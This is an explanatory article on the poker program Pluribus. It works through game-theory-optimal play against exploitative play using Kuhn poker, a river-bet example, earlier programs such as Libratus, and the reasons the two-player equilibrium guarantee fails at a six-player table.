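# Pluribus and game-theory-optimal poker: playing well without adapting to opponents

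## Six-player poker and the idea of an equilibrium strategy

Pluribus is a computer program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most widely played form of poker. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed it at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook AI. Brown and Sandholm (2019) reported that it had beaten a group of elite professionals, each of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker. Earlier programs had beaten experts only in two-player versions of the game.

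Pluribus won with a fixed strategy. It does not adapt to tendencies it could have observed in its opponents (Facebook AI, 2019), whereas a strong human player often watches for someone who folds or bluffs too often and changes course to profit from it. Pluribus responds to the bets in the current hand but carries nothing over from earlier hands. Its play can still be hard to predict because it picks among its options at random, with set probabilities. Using a fixed strategy raises the question of what a player gains and gives up by aiming not to be beaten instead of trying to win the most from each opponent.

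### The game

In the matches that Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, all six players started every hand with 10,000 chips, so each hand was a repetition of the same game. Before the betting began, one player had to put in a small blind of 50 chips and another a big blind of 100. A starting stack was therefore worth 100 big blinds, the usual buy-in.

Each player receives two private cards, and a first round of betting follows. A player can fold, giving up the hand and any chips they have put in the pot; call, matching the largest amount anyone has put in; or raise, putting in more than anyone else so far. The round ends when everyone still in the hand has acted and has contributed the same amount. Three community cards are then dealt face up, and a second round of betting starts. A fourth community card comes before the third round and a fifth before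 the last. If all but one player fold, the remaining player takes the pot. Otherwise, the players still in the hand reveal their cards in a showdown, and the best five-card hand made from a player's two private cards and the five community cards wins. The blinds move one seat for the next hand.

"No-limit" refers to the size of the raises. A player may raise by any whole number of chips, from a minimum of 100 (more if the previous raise was larger) up to the player's remaining stack. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of each bet, which makes the game far smaller. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) puts the two-player, or "heads-up", limit game at just under $10^{14}$ decision points and the heads-up no-limit game at more than $10^{160}$.

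Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind won per hand, written mbb/game. Players prefer big blinds per hundred hands, or bb/100, and 10 mbb/game equals 1 bb/100. Someone who folds every hand heads-up loses 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, an average of 750 mbb/game. Someone who does the same at a six-player table loses one and a half big blinds every six hands, or 250 mbb/game. Moravčík and colleagues say a professional should aim to win 50 mbb/game, and *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) likewise puts strong professionals at around 5 bb/100. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is 5 chips a hand.

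### Strategies, ranges and bluffs

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation where a player might have to act. A situation includes only what the player can see, so two deals that differ only in an opponent's hidden cards count as the same situation, and the strategy must give the same probabilities for both. For example, part of a hold'em strategy might be to raise 80% of the time and otherwise fold when first to act with a pair of sixes. Choosing at random in this way is called mixing.

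A player's range is the set of private hands the player could hold at a given point in the game, with a probability for each. The player's strategy and the betting so far determine the range. For example, if a player raises with every pair and folds everything else, their range after a raise consists of pairs.

Kuhn poker, a toy game from 1950, is small enough to show why good players randomize their play. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a deck containing a jack, a queen and a king. The first player may bet one more chip or pass. After a pass, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet calls or folds, and at a showdown the higher card wins. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists the equilibrium strategies for this game. In all of them, after a pass, the second player always bets with the king, never bets with the queen, and bluffs one time in three with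 the jack, which cannot win a showdown.

The frequency of one in three comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose the first player holds the queen and has passed. The second player is equally likely to have the king or the jack, and bets with every king and a third of the jacks, so a bet comes from a king three times in four. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(+2) + \tfrac{3}{4}(-2) = -1$$

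Folding also loses 1 chip, the one already in the pot, so the first player gains nothing by calling more or less often. If the second player never bluffed, the first player could safely fold every queen, and the second player would win nothing extra by betting a king. If the second player bluffed with every jack, calling would break even, which is one chip better than folding.

*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) states the general rule behind this. When an equilibrium strategy mixes two actions in the same situation, both must be worth the same against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, since otherwise the player would gain by choosing the better one more often. Darren Elias, a professional who lost to Pluribus, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) that "its major strength is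 its ability to use mixed strategies". He added that humans try to do the same, but most cannot mix their actions in a perfectly random way and do so consistently.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

Poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the others lose. If a casino takes a fee from each pot, the players together lose slightly more than they win. A best response is the strategy that wins the most against known strategies of the other players. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always throws rock is to throw paper every time. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only their own. Each strategy in the list is called an equilibrium strategy.

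In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium strategy is to throw each of the three with probability one third. Score a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Whatever the opponent throws, the equal mix wins, loses and ties equally often:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0) = 0$$

Against a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability, every throw averages zero, so every pattern of throws does too. This holds even if the player announces the plan in advance. But the equal mix can't win on average either. Against an opponent who always throws rock, it still averages zero, while always throwing paper would win every round.

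Suppose a player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this always throws paper, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter, for an average gain of a quarter of a point per round. This gain is the strategy's exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent wins beyond what they would win if both players used equilibrium strategies. The equal mix has an exploitability of zero, and always throwing rock has an exploitability of one.

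John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends the guarantee from this game to every finite two-player zero-sum game:

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y) \;=\; v$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two players' strategies and $u(x,y)$ is what the first player wins on average. On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent then picks the reply that minimizes $u$. On the right, the opponent commits first. Committing first is a handicap if players can't mix. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has to announce a single throw loses, so the left side is −1 and the right side is +1. If players can mix, both sides equal zero. The number $v$ is the value of the game. A strategy $x^*$ that reaches the maximum on the left satisfies $u(x^*,y) \ge v$ against every possible $y$, and the exploitability of any other strategy $x$ is $v - \min_y u(x,y)$.

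The theorem guarantees only the value of the game, which may be less than zero. In Kuhn poker the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average even with perfect play, because acting first gives information away. Seats are also unequal in real poker. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, showed that the dealer's seat in the heads-up limit game is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/game. These advantages cancel only when the players alternate seats, and the guarantee of at least $v$ then becomes a guarantee of no loss on average. An equilibrium player can still lose any particular hand or a long run of them. The guarantee also requires exactly two players, since with three or more, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy can lose on average.

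Poker favours the equilibrium player in a way that rock-paper-scissors does not. In rock-paper-scissors, no throw is a mistake against the equal mix, but many poker actions lose chips against an equilibrium strategy, even though the player using it does nothing to provoke or detect the error. How much an opponent loses depends on which equilibrium strategy they face. Kuhn poker has a family of equilibrium strategies for the first player, all of which guarantee the same average result at worst. At one end of the family, the first player never opens the betting; at the other, the first player bets with every king and a third of the jacks. If the second player mistakenly calls bets with the jack, they lose an extra chip to the betting strategy whenever the deal is king against jack, which is one deal in six. The same mistake loses nothing against the passive strategy, because the first player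 never makes the bet.

### The programs before Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm point out that the superhuman programs for two-player games, from checkers to poker, all came from trying to approximate an equilibrium, not from trying to detect and exploit an opponent's weaknesses. The first landmark in poker was Cepheus, which Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced in January 2015. It plays heads-up limit hold'em with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game. A perfect opponent playing 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years would play about 61 million hands, and the luck of the cards would still be enough to hide an edge of 1 mbb/game. Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially solved" on that basis.

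No-limit hold'em was too large for the same treatment. In 2015 a program called Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/game. DeepStack, also largely from Alberta, worked out its play at each decision instead of computing a whole strategy in advance, and used a neural network to estimate the value of what lay further ahead. Late in 2016 it played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 492 mbb/game. That margin somewhat overstates its strength because its opponents were not specialists in the heads-up game, as Brown and Sandholm note in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. In January 2017 their own program, Libratus, beat four heads-up specialists by 147 mbb/game over 120,000 hands.

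Each night, Libratus took the bet sizes its opponents had used most, chose some that its prepared strategy covered poorly, and computed replies to them. These were mostly repairs to its own strategy, meant to work against any opponent, and Brown and Sandholm write that "to a first approximation" the program did not exploit its opponents. Pluribus followed two years later and reused much of Libratus's code and many of its ideas, but the two-player guarantee does not extend to six-player poker.

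### What poker players mean by "GTO"

Players call equilibrium play game-theory optimal, or GTO, though the poker coach Michael Acevedo concedes that they apply the term "somewhat loosely". Acevedo (2022), in *Exploring Modern Poker Theory*, treats it as a synonym for Nash equilibrium, but points out that nobody has found a full solution of poker. Players instead study the output of solvers, programs that approximate an equilibrium for one part of the game. For example, a solver's strategy for a tournament player with 50 big blinds might be to open the betting with about 15% of hands from the first seat to act at a full table, and with about 53% from the dealer's seat, where only the two blinds are still to act. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* defines a GTO strategy as an approximate equilibrium strategy computed by a solver.

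The approximation can be rough. GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training, runs a heads-up program that in 2022 beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Both programs aim at equilibrium play. A true equilibrium strategy could not have lost that match except by luck, so Slumbot at least must have been far from equilibrium.

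Poker players use the term "GTO" even more loosely. The glossary of *Playing the Player* (2025) defines it as "a style of play" that aims to be mathematically unexploitable. In this sense, a person can "play GTO" without knowing any equilibrium. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* contrasts GTO with "exploitative" play, which departs from equilibrium to profit from a particular opponent's mistakes, and reports that most top players blend the two.

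Pluribus fits the loose sense of GTO well because it aims for balance and does not adapt to its opponents. It does not fit the strict sense. Brown and Sandholm state that their algorithms are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players, and nobody has measured how far the resulting strategy is from one. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (Sonawane and Chheda, 2024) calls GTO "perfect poker" and wrongly places Pluribus among "exploitative, neural models", although Pluribus keeps no model of its opponents and its strategy came from a self-play algorithm without a neural network. It is safest to say that Pluribus uses near-equilibrium methods, which provably approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but have no such proof for six-player poker.

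## Choosing between a guaranteed result and the largest winnings

In a two-player game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a certain average result. To win more, the player has to guess how the opponent plays, and can lose if the guess is wrong or the opponent changes strategy. Both the gain and the risk can be calculated for a single bet at the end of a hand.

### One bet on the river

Suppose two players reach the river, the round of betting after the fifth community card, with 100 chips in the pot. The bettor has the best hand half the time and a worthless hand otherwise, and knows which it is. The caller has a hand that beats the worthless one and loses to the best one. The bettor may bet 100 chips or check (pass without betting). If the bettor checks, the players show their cards and the better hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets, the caller either folds or puts in 100 chips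 to call.

Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, call this game Basic Endgame and give an example from five-card stud, an older form of poker in which most cards lie face up. The bettor shows a five, six, seven and eight, and the caller shows two kings. The bettor wins with a straight if the hidden card is a four or a nine, and loses otherwise. They warn that real players would rarely agree on the chance that the bettor has the winning card, and that the caller's own hidden card gives some information about that chance. Chris Ferguson, one of the two, is a professional who later played against Pluribus.

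The bettor should always bet with the best hand, because the bettor wins the pot either way and gains another 100 chips if the caller calls. The bettor still has to choose $b$, the share of worthless hands to bluff with, and the caller has to choose $c$, the share of bets to call. The bettor's take is the number of chips the bettor gains from this point on, counting the pot as belonging to neither player yet.

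The best hand takes 200 chips after a call and 100 after a fold, or $100 + 100c$ on average. A bluff loses 100 after a call and wins 100 after a fold, or $100 - 200c$ on average. A worthless hand that checks takes nothing. Each kind of hand comes up half the time, so the bettor's expected take is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100 + 100c) + \tfrac{1}{2}b(100 - 200c) \;=\; 50 + 50c + 50b - 100bc$$

The caller gets whatever remains of the 100-chip pot.

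In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own number. A bluff breaks even when $100 - 200c = 0$, so $c = 1/2$. If the caller called less often, the bettor would bluff with every worthless hand, and if the caller called more often, the bettor would never bluff. The caller risks 100 chips to win 200, the pot plus the bet, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. The bettor always bets the best hand, which comes up half the time. The bettor must therefore bluff with another quarter of all hands, which is half of the worthless ones, so $b = 1/2$.

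With $b = 1/2$, the expected take is

$$50 + 50c + 25 - 50c = 75$$

The terms in $c$ cancel, so the bettor gets 75 chips on average whatever the caller does. Another way of writing the general formula makes the structure plainer:

$$75 - 100\left(b - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The bettor's take differs from 75 only when the bluffing and calling frequencies both differ from one half. The bettor takes more than 75 by bluffing too little against someone who calls too much, or by bluffing too much against someone who calls too little. The take falls below 75 when both frequencies are above one half or both are below it.

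The caller calls half the time because a bluff here risks 100 chips to win 100. How often the bettor has the best hand doesn't matter, provided it is less than two thirds of the time. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the same answer for pot-limit games, where the largest bet allowed is the size of the pot. A guest lecturer at MIT OpenCourseWare works through a version in which the bettor draws one card from a full deck and wins only with a spade. The caller still calls half the time, but the bettor has fewer good hands and so bluffs with only one non-spade in six. The lecturer suggests doing this without dice by bluffing with the higher half of the hearts.

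### What a departure gains and risks

The table gives the bettor's expected take for several choices by each player.

| Share of worthless hands bluffed | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| A quarter | 62.5 | 75 | 87.5 |
| Half (equilibrium) | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| All | 100 | 75 | 50 |

Against an opponent who calls every bet, a bettor who never bluffs wins an average of 100 chips, the whole pot, which is 25 more than the equilibrium strategy would earn. If the opponent starts folding to every bet, the same bettor wins only 50. A bettor who always bluffs wins 100 chips against an opponent who always folds, but only 50 if the opponent starts calling. Bluffing with a quarter of the worthless hands is halfway between never bluffing and the equilibrium strategy. Compared with equilibrium, it gains 12.5 chips against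 an opponent who always calls and loses 12.5 against one who always folds. In this game the possible gain always equals the possible loss, and the bettor can choose only how large to make both.

An article in Plus, a mathematics magazine, describes two players in a similar game. One bluffs every time, the other notices and starts calling every time, and the first then stops bluffing. Once the caller notices, they should start folding, which makes bluffing profitable again, so the cycle can repeat.

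The caller can tell how often the bettor bluffs by counting bets, even without seeing the bettor's cards. A bettor who never bluffs bets on half of all hands, an equilibrium bettor bets on three quarters, and one who always bluffs bets on every hand. Suppose the bettor stops bluffing against someone who always calls, and gains 25 chips a hand for 40 hands. If the caller then switches to folding and the bettor takes another 40 hands to react, the bettor loses all 1,000 chips gained.

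This doesn't mean that the bettor needs to be certain before departing from equilibrium. Suppose the bettor thinks there is an 80% chance that the caller will go on calling everything and a 20% chance that the caller has switched to folding everything. Never bluffing then takes an average of

$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 50 = 90$$

This is well above 75. A bettor who has any reliable reason to think that the caller calls too often should bluff less. The equilibrium strategy is the right choice when the bettor has no such reason, or when the caller can work out what the bettor is doing and respond.

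### Which mistakes a fixed strategy profits from

The equilibrium bettor wins 75 chips from a caller who never folds and 75 from one who always folds. Both callers are playing badly, since a bettor who knew their habits would win 100, but their mistakes don't lose them any extra chips against the equilibrium strategy.

Other mistakes do lose chips. Suppose an overly cautious bettor never bets the best hand. That hand still wins the pot at the showdown, which is worth 50 chips on average. Worthless hands win nothing on average against a caller who calls half the time, whether or not the bettor bluffs with them. The bettor's average winnings therefore drop from 75 chips to 50, and the caller's rise from 25 to 50 even though the caller hasn't changed strategy.

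Even here the caller could win more by adapting. If the bettor still bluffs with half of the worthless hands, every bet is now a bluff, and a caller who realized this and always called would get 75 chips. The equilibrium caller therefore gets 25 of the 50 extra chips available from the mistake.

In any two-player zero-sum game, a player using the equilibrium strategy $x^*$ wins more than the minimax value $v$ only when the opponent's strategy $y$ is not a best response to it; if $y$ is a best response, $u(x^*, y) = v$. Calling and folding are both best responses to a bettor who bluffs half the time, so the bettor gains nothing extra however the opponent mixes them. Checking the best hand is not a best response to a caller who calls half the time, so the caller gains when the opponent does it.

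Accounts of equilibrium play are often imprecise about what it guarantees. Goykhman (2018), in *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker*, writes that an equilibrium player has a guaranteed positive expectation against an opponent who does not follow the equilibrium. The caller who never folds is a counterexample. Brown and Sandholm write that the equilibrium player wins on average if the opponent ever chooses "suboptimal actions". This is correct only if "suboptimal" describes actions that lose chips against the equilibrium strategy.

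An experiment by Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, shows how much less an equilibrium strategy can win than a best response. They used Leduc hold'em, a two-player game with six cards and two betting rounds, small enough for a computer to find an almost exact equilibrium. They built twelve flawed opponents by shifting the equilibrium strategy's probabilities towards calling, folding or raising, but only in situations where it already mixed actions. The worst, a "maniac" who raises far too often, would lose 1.26 big blinds a hand to a best response. It lost about 0.02 against the equilibrium strategy, and all twelve results were within 0.05 of zero. This follows from the design, since every action the opponents took was still a best response to the equilibrium strategy. Real players also take actions that lose money against the equilibrium strategy, so an equilibrium player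 would win more from them.

Libratus beat its four opponents with almost no attempt to exploit them, which suggests that even specialists often make costly mistakes. Bet sizes may partly explain this. Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, said that humans typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot and balance only one or two sizes, while Libratus could balance ten and would bet up to twenty times the pot.

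In the river example, the bettor wins more on average with a larger bet. Suppose the rules let the bettor bet 200 chips instead of 100. In equilibrium the caller calls a third of the time, and the best hand wins $100 + 200/3$, or about 167 chips. Bluffs again break even, so the bettor's average winnings rise from 75 chips to about 83. A bettor who keeps betting only 100, against a caller who still calls bets of that size half the time, wins about 8 chips less per hand on average.

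Ferguson and Ferguson report Cutler's result that, in this case, the caller can call the smaller bet anywhere from half to two thirds of the time and keep the full guarantee. A caller who calls half the time gains when the opponent bets small with the best hand, but not when the opponent makes a small bluff. Calling two thirds of the time gains only from small bluffs, and calling at a rate in between gains something from both. As in Kuhn poker, the mistakes a player profits from depend on which equilibrium strategy the player chooses.

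Self-play may not find the equilibrium strategy that wins the most from an opponent's mistakes. Goykhman studied a game in which each player receives a random number instead of cards, and the second player has infinitely many equilibrium strategies. Counterfactual regret minimization, the self-play method that Pluribus used in a modified form, settled on an arbitrary one. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the most successful strategies, usually found the one that gained the most from the first player's mistakes.

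### Why Brown and Sandholm used a fixed strategy

A program could in principle start with an equilibrium strategy and shift towards exploitation as it learned an opponent's weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm give two reasons for not building Pluribus that way. First, a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone becomes exploitable in turn, because the opponent can change strategy at any moment. They mention that some restricted forms of exploitation avoid this. Second, outside small games, existing methods required too many hands to compete with humans at spotting weaknesses.

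Sandholm had already faced the same decision with Libratus. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Tuomas Sandholm*, he said that his group had methods for combining opponent modelling with game theory but that he chose not to turn them on. The professionals had few weaknesses to exploit, and they were among the world's leading experts in counter-exploitation. In the river example, such an opponent calls close to half the time, so bluffing less would gain little, and the opponent would quickly notice if the bluffs stopped.

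Brown described the aim in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) as a strategy that opponents could not beat even if they knew it. He argued that humans are good at finding weaknesses, so a designer can't assume they will keep playing as they did before. Brown and Sandholm point to the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, where programs beat top players, but humans with more experience learned to beat the programs. They suggest this may have happened because the methods behind those programs did not guarantee an equilibrium.

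Their approach also left out information that human players value. Sandholm and Brown said that Libratus kept no statistics on its opponents and never looked at their cards, even when the players revealed them. It also ignored how long opponents took to act, though the humans could use the program's timing. They considered using such cues a form of exploitation and doubted that it would help against professionals, who hide them well. They thought it far more important that the program have no pattern that humans could discover, such as never bluffing.

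The first of the two reasons is strong when the opponent is a professional who studies the program for days, but much weaker when the opponent has called too often for years and will probably continue to. The second was a judgement about the methods of 2019, and it might not hold for better ones.

### The case for exploitation

Yi and Yi (2025) take the opposing view in *Beyond Game Theory Optimal*, arguing that real opponents keep departing from equilibrium and that the largest profits come from detecting and exploiting this during the game. Their experiments do little to support the claim, since they measure how closely several algorithms match a simple stand-in for equilibrium play in artificial situations. But the argument doesn't depend on those experiments. In the river example, the equilibrium bettor gives up 25 chips, a quarter of the pot, every time the situation comes up against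 someone who never folds.

Defenders of equilibrium methods accept that these methods may not win the most. Sandholm said in the same interview that a game-theoretic strategy is unbeatable but does not beat a weak opponent by as much as possible. The MIT lecturer also told students that game-theory-optimal play is not necessarily the best way to play, even with only two players. Goykhman goes further and calls maximal exploitation the correct strategy once an opponent is known to depart from equilibrium.

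The casino's fee is another reason to adapt to opponents. A player who alternates seats and breaks even against every opponent loses money after paying the fee, so a professional must win enough from opponents' mistakes to cover it. Equilibrium play profits from only some of those mistakes.

Poker players argued over the two approaches for years. Brown recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Noam Brown* that many once dismissed game theory and thought the skill lay in reading the other person. Then some players began to approximate equilibrium strategies without adapting much to their opponents, and Libratus won its match the same way. Libratus did not face weak players, so its win doesn't show which approach wins more from them.

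Exploiting even a weak opponent is also difficult because a player has to estimate the opponent's strategy from a limited number of hands. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* that a best response to a wrong estimate is not guaranteed to be safe. In the river example, a bettor who stops bluffing because of a few lucky calls wins 70 chips instead of 75 if the caller's true frequency is 40%, but loses nothing by the error if it is exactly one half.

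The same arithmetic applies against any fixed equilibrium strategy. A bettor who stops bluffing against an equilibrium caller still gets 75 chips, however long the match lasts, because the caller will never respond by folding more. A player who never adapts therefore does not exploit habits that an observant human would.

### Conditions that favour each goal

The choice depends mostly on the opponents and on how much a player can learn about them.

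- Weak opponents favour exploitation, and strong ones favour the guarantee. Caen and colleagues trained a program to exploit the flawed Leduc players, and it won 0.82 big blinds a hand more than the equilibrium strategy did against the worst of them. Against a player who called slightly too often, it won 0.17 less.
- Exploitation is safer when opponents can't or won't adapt. A simple program with a fixed rule can't change its play, and a casual player may not notice that anyone is exploiting them. In the main Pluribus experiment, each professional kept the same alias throughout, so the players could track one another's tendencies over 10,000 hands.
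- A long match gives an exploiter time to learn and then profit. In a short one, learning may cost more than it returns, and *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) cites work by Hoehn and colleagues that measured this cost. Even in the river example, 100 bets pin down the caller's frequency only to within about ten percentage points either way, and full hold'em has a vast number of such situations. More hands also give the opponent more time to study the exploiter.
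- Records from earlier games can make up for a short match. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that opponent modelling usually relies on expert knowledge of the game and databases of past play, which are often unavailable. A player with no data has nothing on which to base a departure from equilibrium.
- The number of opponents affects both goals. With two players, the guarantee gives a strong reason to stay with an equilibrium strategy when in doubt. With six, an exploiter has five people to model at once, and a change that profits from one of them may expose the player to another. But the fixed strategy has lost its guarantee too, so at Pluribus's table the warning that exploitation makes a player beatable carries less weight than it did for Libratus.

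## Setting the goal when there are more than two players

An equilibrium strategy can lose on average when there are three or more players, so Brown and Sandholm had to decide what a six-player program should aim for before building one.

### Why the two-player guarantee fails

The guarantee for two players holds because one player loses only what the other wins. Suppose Ann and Bob both play equilibrium strategies, and Bob then changes his. By the definition of an equilibrium, Bob can't gain from the change, so Ann can't lose from it.

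Now suppose Carol joins the game. Ann's winnings are the opposite of what the other two win between them:

$$u_{\text{Ann}} = -(u_{\text{Bob}} + u_{\text{Carol}})$$

Bob still can't gain by changing his strategy alone. But a change that leaves his own winnings the same, or lowers them, can raise Carol's and reduce Ann's. Bob and Carol can also change strategies at the same time, but the definition of an equilibrium covers only changes by one player.

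Having several equilibria causes another problem. In a two-player zero-sum game, players can take their strategies from different equilibria and the result is still an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand game to show that this may not hold with more players. In this game, the players all choose places around a circle at the same moment, and each tries to end up far from the others.

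Three players stand on a clock face, and each scores the distance in hours to the nearest rival. If each player settles on a single point, they are in equilibrium only when they stand four hours apart, and each then scores 4. Rotating this arrangement gives another equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Suppose each player works out a different one. The first finds 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and goes to 12, the second finds 1, 5 and 9 and goes to 5, and the third finds 3, 7 and 11 and goes to 11.

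Each player has played their part in a valid equilibrium, but their combined choices aren't an equilibrium. The first and third players stand one hour apart and score 1 each, while the second scores 5, and the first could triple their score by moving to 2 o'clock. If all three chose an hour at random, they would be evenly spaced only once in 72 tries on average. Choosing random points on the ring is also an equilibrium and needs no coordination, but each player scores only 2 on average.

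### Moving winnings between opponents

Similar problems appear in three-player Kuhn poker, a small poker game. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) found a family of equilibria for it in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*. The rules are the same as in the two-player game, except that the deck also has an ace, the highest card.

In every equilibrium of this family, the first player starts by checking. The second player may then bluff with a jack or a queen. Let $\beta$ be how often the second player does so with whichever of the two cards they bluff more, which can be anything from zero to one quarter. The players' average winnings per hand, in chips, are

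$$u_1 = -\tfrac{1}{24}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\beta\right), \qquad u_2 = -\tfrac{1}{48}, \qquad u_3 = \tfrac{1}{24}(1+\beta)$$

The table gives the average totals over 960 hands in the same seats.

| Second player's bluffing | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ($\beta = 0$) | −20 | −20 | +40 |
| As often as possible ($\beta = 1/4$) | −30 | −20 | +50 |

The second player can move 10 chips from the first player to the third at no cost. The first player can't prevent it, because their strategy is already a best response in both cases.

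Rotating the seats doesn't restore the guarantee. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol sit in that order and each plays 960 hands in each seat. Bob bluffs as often as possible when he acts second, while Ann and Carol never bluff from that seat. Ann loses 30 chips acting first and 20 acting second, and wins 40 acting third, so she is down 10 overall. Carol is up 10 and Bob breaks even. Ann has played an equilibrium strategy in every seat and still loses on average, though only about a third of a chip per hundred hands.

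Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found the same freedom to move winnings in an even smaller game when the pot is large enough, and noted that it could matter when the same people play repeatedly. For example, a player could use it to reward one opponent and punish another.

When players choose different equilibria from the family, their combined strategies can also fail to form an equilibrium. After two checks, the third player can bluff half the time with the jack or half the time with the queen. Suppose the second player holds the queen, the third player bets and the first player folds. If the third player bluffs with jacks, calling with the queen breaks even, and in some equilibria the second player calls one time in eight. But if the third player bluffs with queens, the bet must come from the ace because the second player holds the queen, so every call loses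 a chip. In an example from Szafron and colleagues, this raises the second player's loss from 20 chips to 30 over 960 hands, although each player is using a strategy from an equilibrium.

Some choices are safer than others. A second player who bluffs equally often with the jack and the queen never makes the losing call, and is guaranteed to do no worse than −20, but only if the others also use strategies from the family.

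*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) tested one of these safer strategies against opponents that might not be playing an equilibrium. The opponents were ten programs from a class project, whose methods ranged from fixed rules to neural networks and opponent modelling. Every group of three played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six seating orders, with the same cards repeated across orders.

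The equilibrium strategy finished first with a score of 2.81, in units of 100,000 chips. The best class project scored 2.54 and the worst −9.56. The ranking at the top is uncertain because the lead is narrow and the eleven totals add up to −1.77 when they should add up to zero. The opponents were class projects, not experts, but the strategy did well against a varied field without any guarantee that it would.

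### Finding an equilibrium, and the goal that replaced it

That experiment could use an exact equilibrium because the game is tiny. In two-player zero-sum games, algorithms can find an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. With three or more players, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a large class that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

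Poker is zero-sum, but with more than two players this doesn't make an equilibrium easier to find. Any two-player game that isn't zero-sum can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who makes no decisions and pays or collects whatever brings the total to zero. An equilibrium of the new game gives an equilibrium of the original. Brown and Sandholm use this argument to show that three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve as two-player games of any kind. Even approximating an equilibrium is hard in theory, except in special cases. When they wrote, the best algorithm guaranteed to find an equilibrium with more than two players could handle only a handful of strategies per player.

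Exact methods have improved since then, but only on very small games. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) solved three-player Kuhn poker in under 2.5 seconds, after removing actions that are clearly mistakes. The hardness results describe the worst case, and hold'em might be easier, but it is far too large for these methods.

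With more than two players, a Nash equilibrium is hard to find and may not be worth playing. Brown and Sandholm thought no other concept from game theory had convincingly overcome these problems, so their goal for six-player poker was a program that consistently beats human opponents in practice, including elite professionals. Facebook AI says this is what "superhuman" performance usually means.

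A match can test whether a program meets this goal. Nobody has computed an equilibrium for six-player hold'em, so nobody can check a strategy against one. But the result of a match depends on the opponents, whereas the two-player guarantee holds against any opponent. A strategy that beats one group of professionals might lose to another, or to the same group after a year of studying it.

### What self-play guarantees with more players

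Brown and Sandholm had given up equilibrium as the goal, but they still used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a self-play algorithm that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in past iterations. CFR keeps some of its guarantees with any number of players.

One concerns regret, which is how much more a player would have won over the whole of self-play by using the best single strategy in hindsight. After $T$ iterations, player $i$'s total regret is

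$$R_i^T = \max_{s}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_i(s,\,s_{-i}^t) - u_i(s_i^t,\,s_{-i}^t)\right]$$

Here $s_i^t$ is the player's strategy at iteration $t$, and $s_{-i}^t$ is everyone else's. With CFR, this total grows more slowly than $T$ in every finite game, so the average regret per iteration approaches zero or falls below it. For example, if the total grew as the square root of $T$, it would be about 1,000 after a million iterations, or 0.001 per iteration.

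Low regret means that the players' average strategies are close to an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, but it does not guarantee this with more players. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and a third player makes no choice and pays the other two. If both choose left, each receives 2 chips. If both choose right, each receives 1. Otherwise they receive nothing.

Suppose also that in self-play both happen to choose left on odd iterations and right on even ones. Each averages 1.5 chips. Always choosing left would have averaged 1 and always choosing right 0.5, so neither player has any regret. Each player's average strategy is to choose left half the time. But if they follow these strategies independently, they match only half the time, and each averages 0.75 chips. Either could raise this to 1 by always choosing left, so the average strategies don't form an equilibrium.

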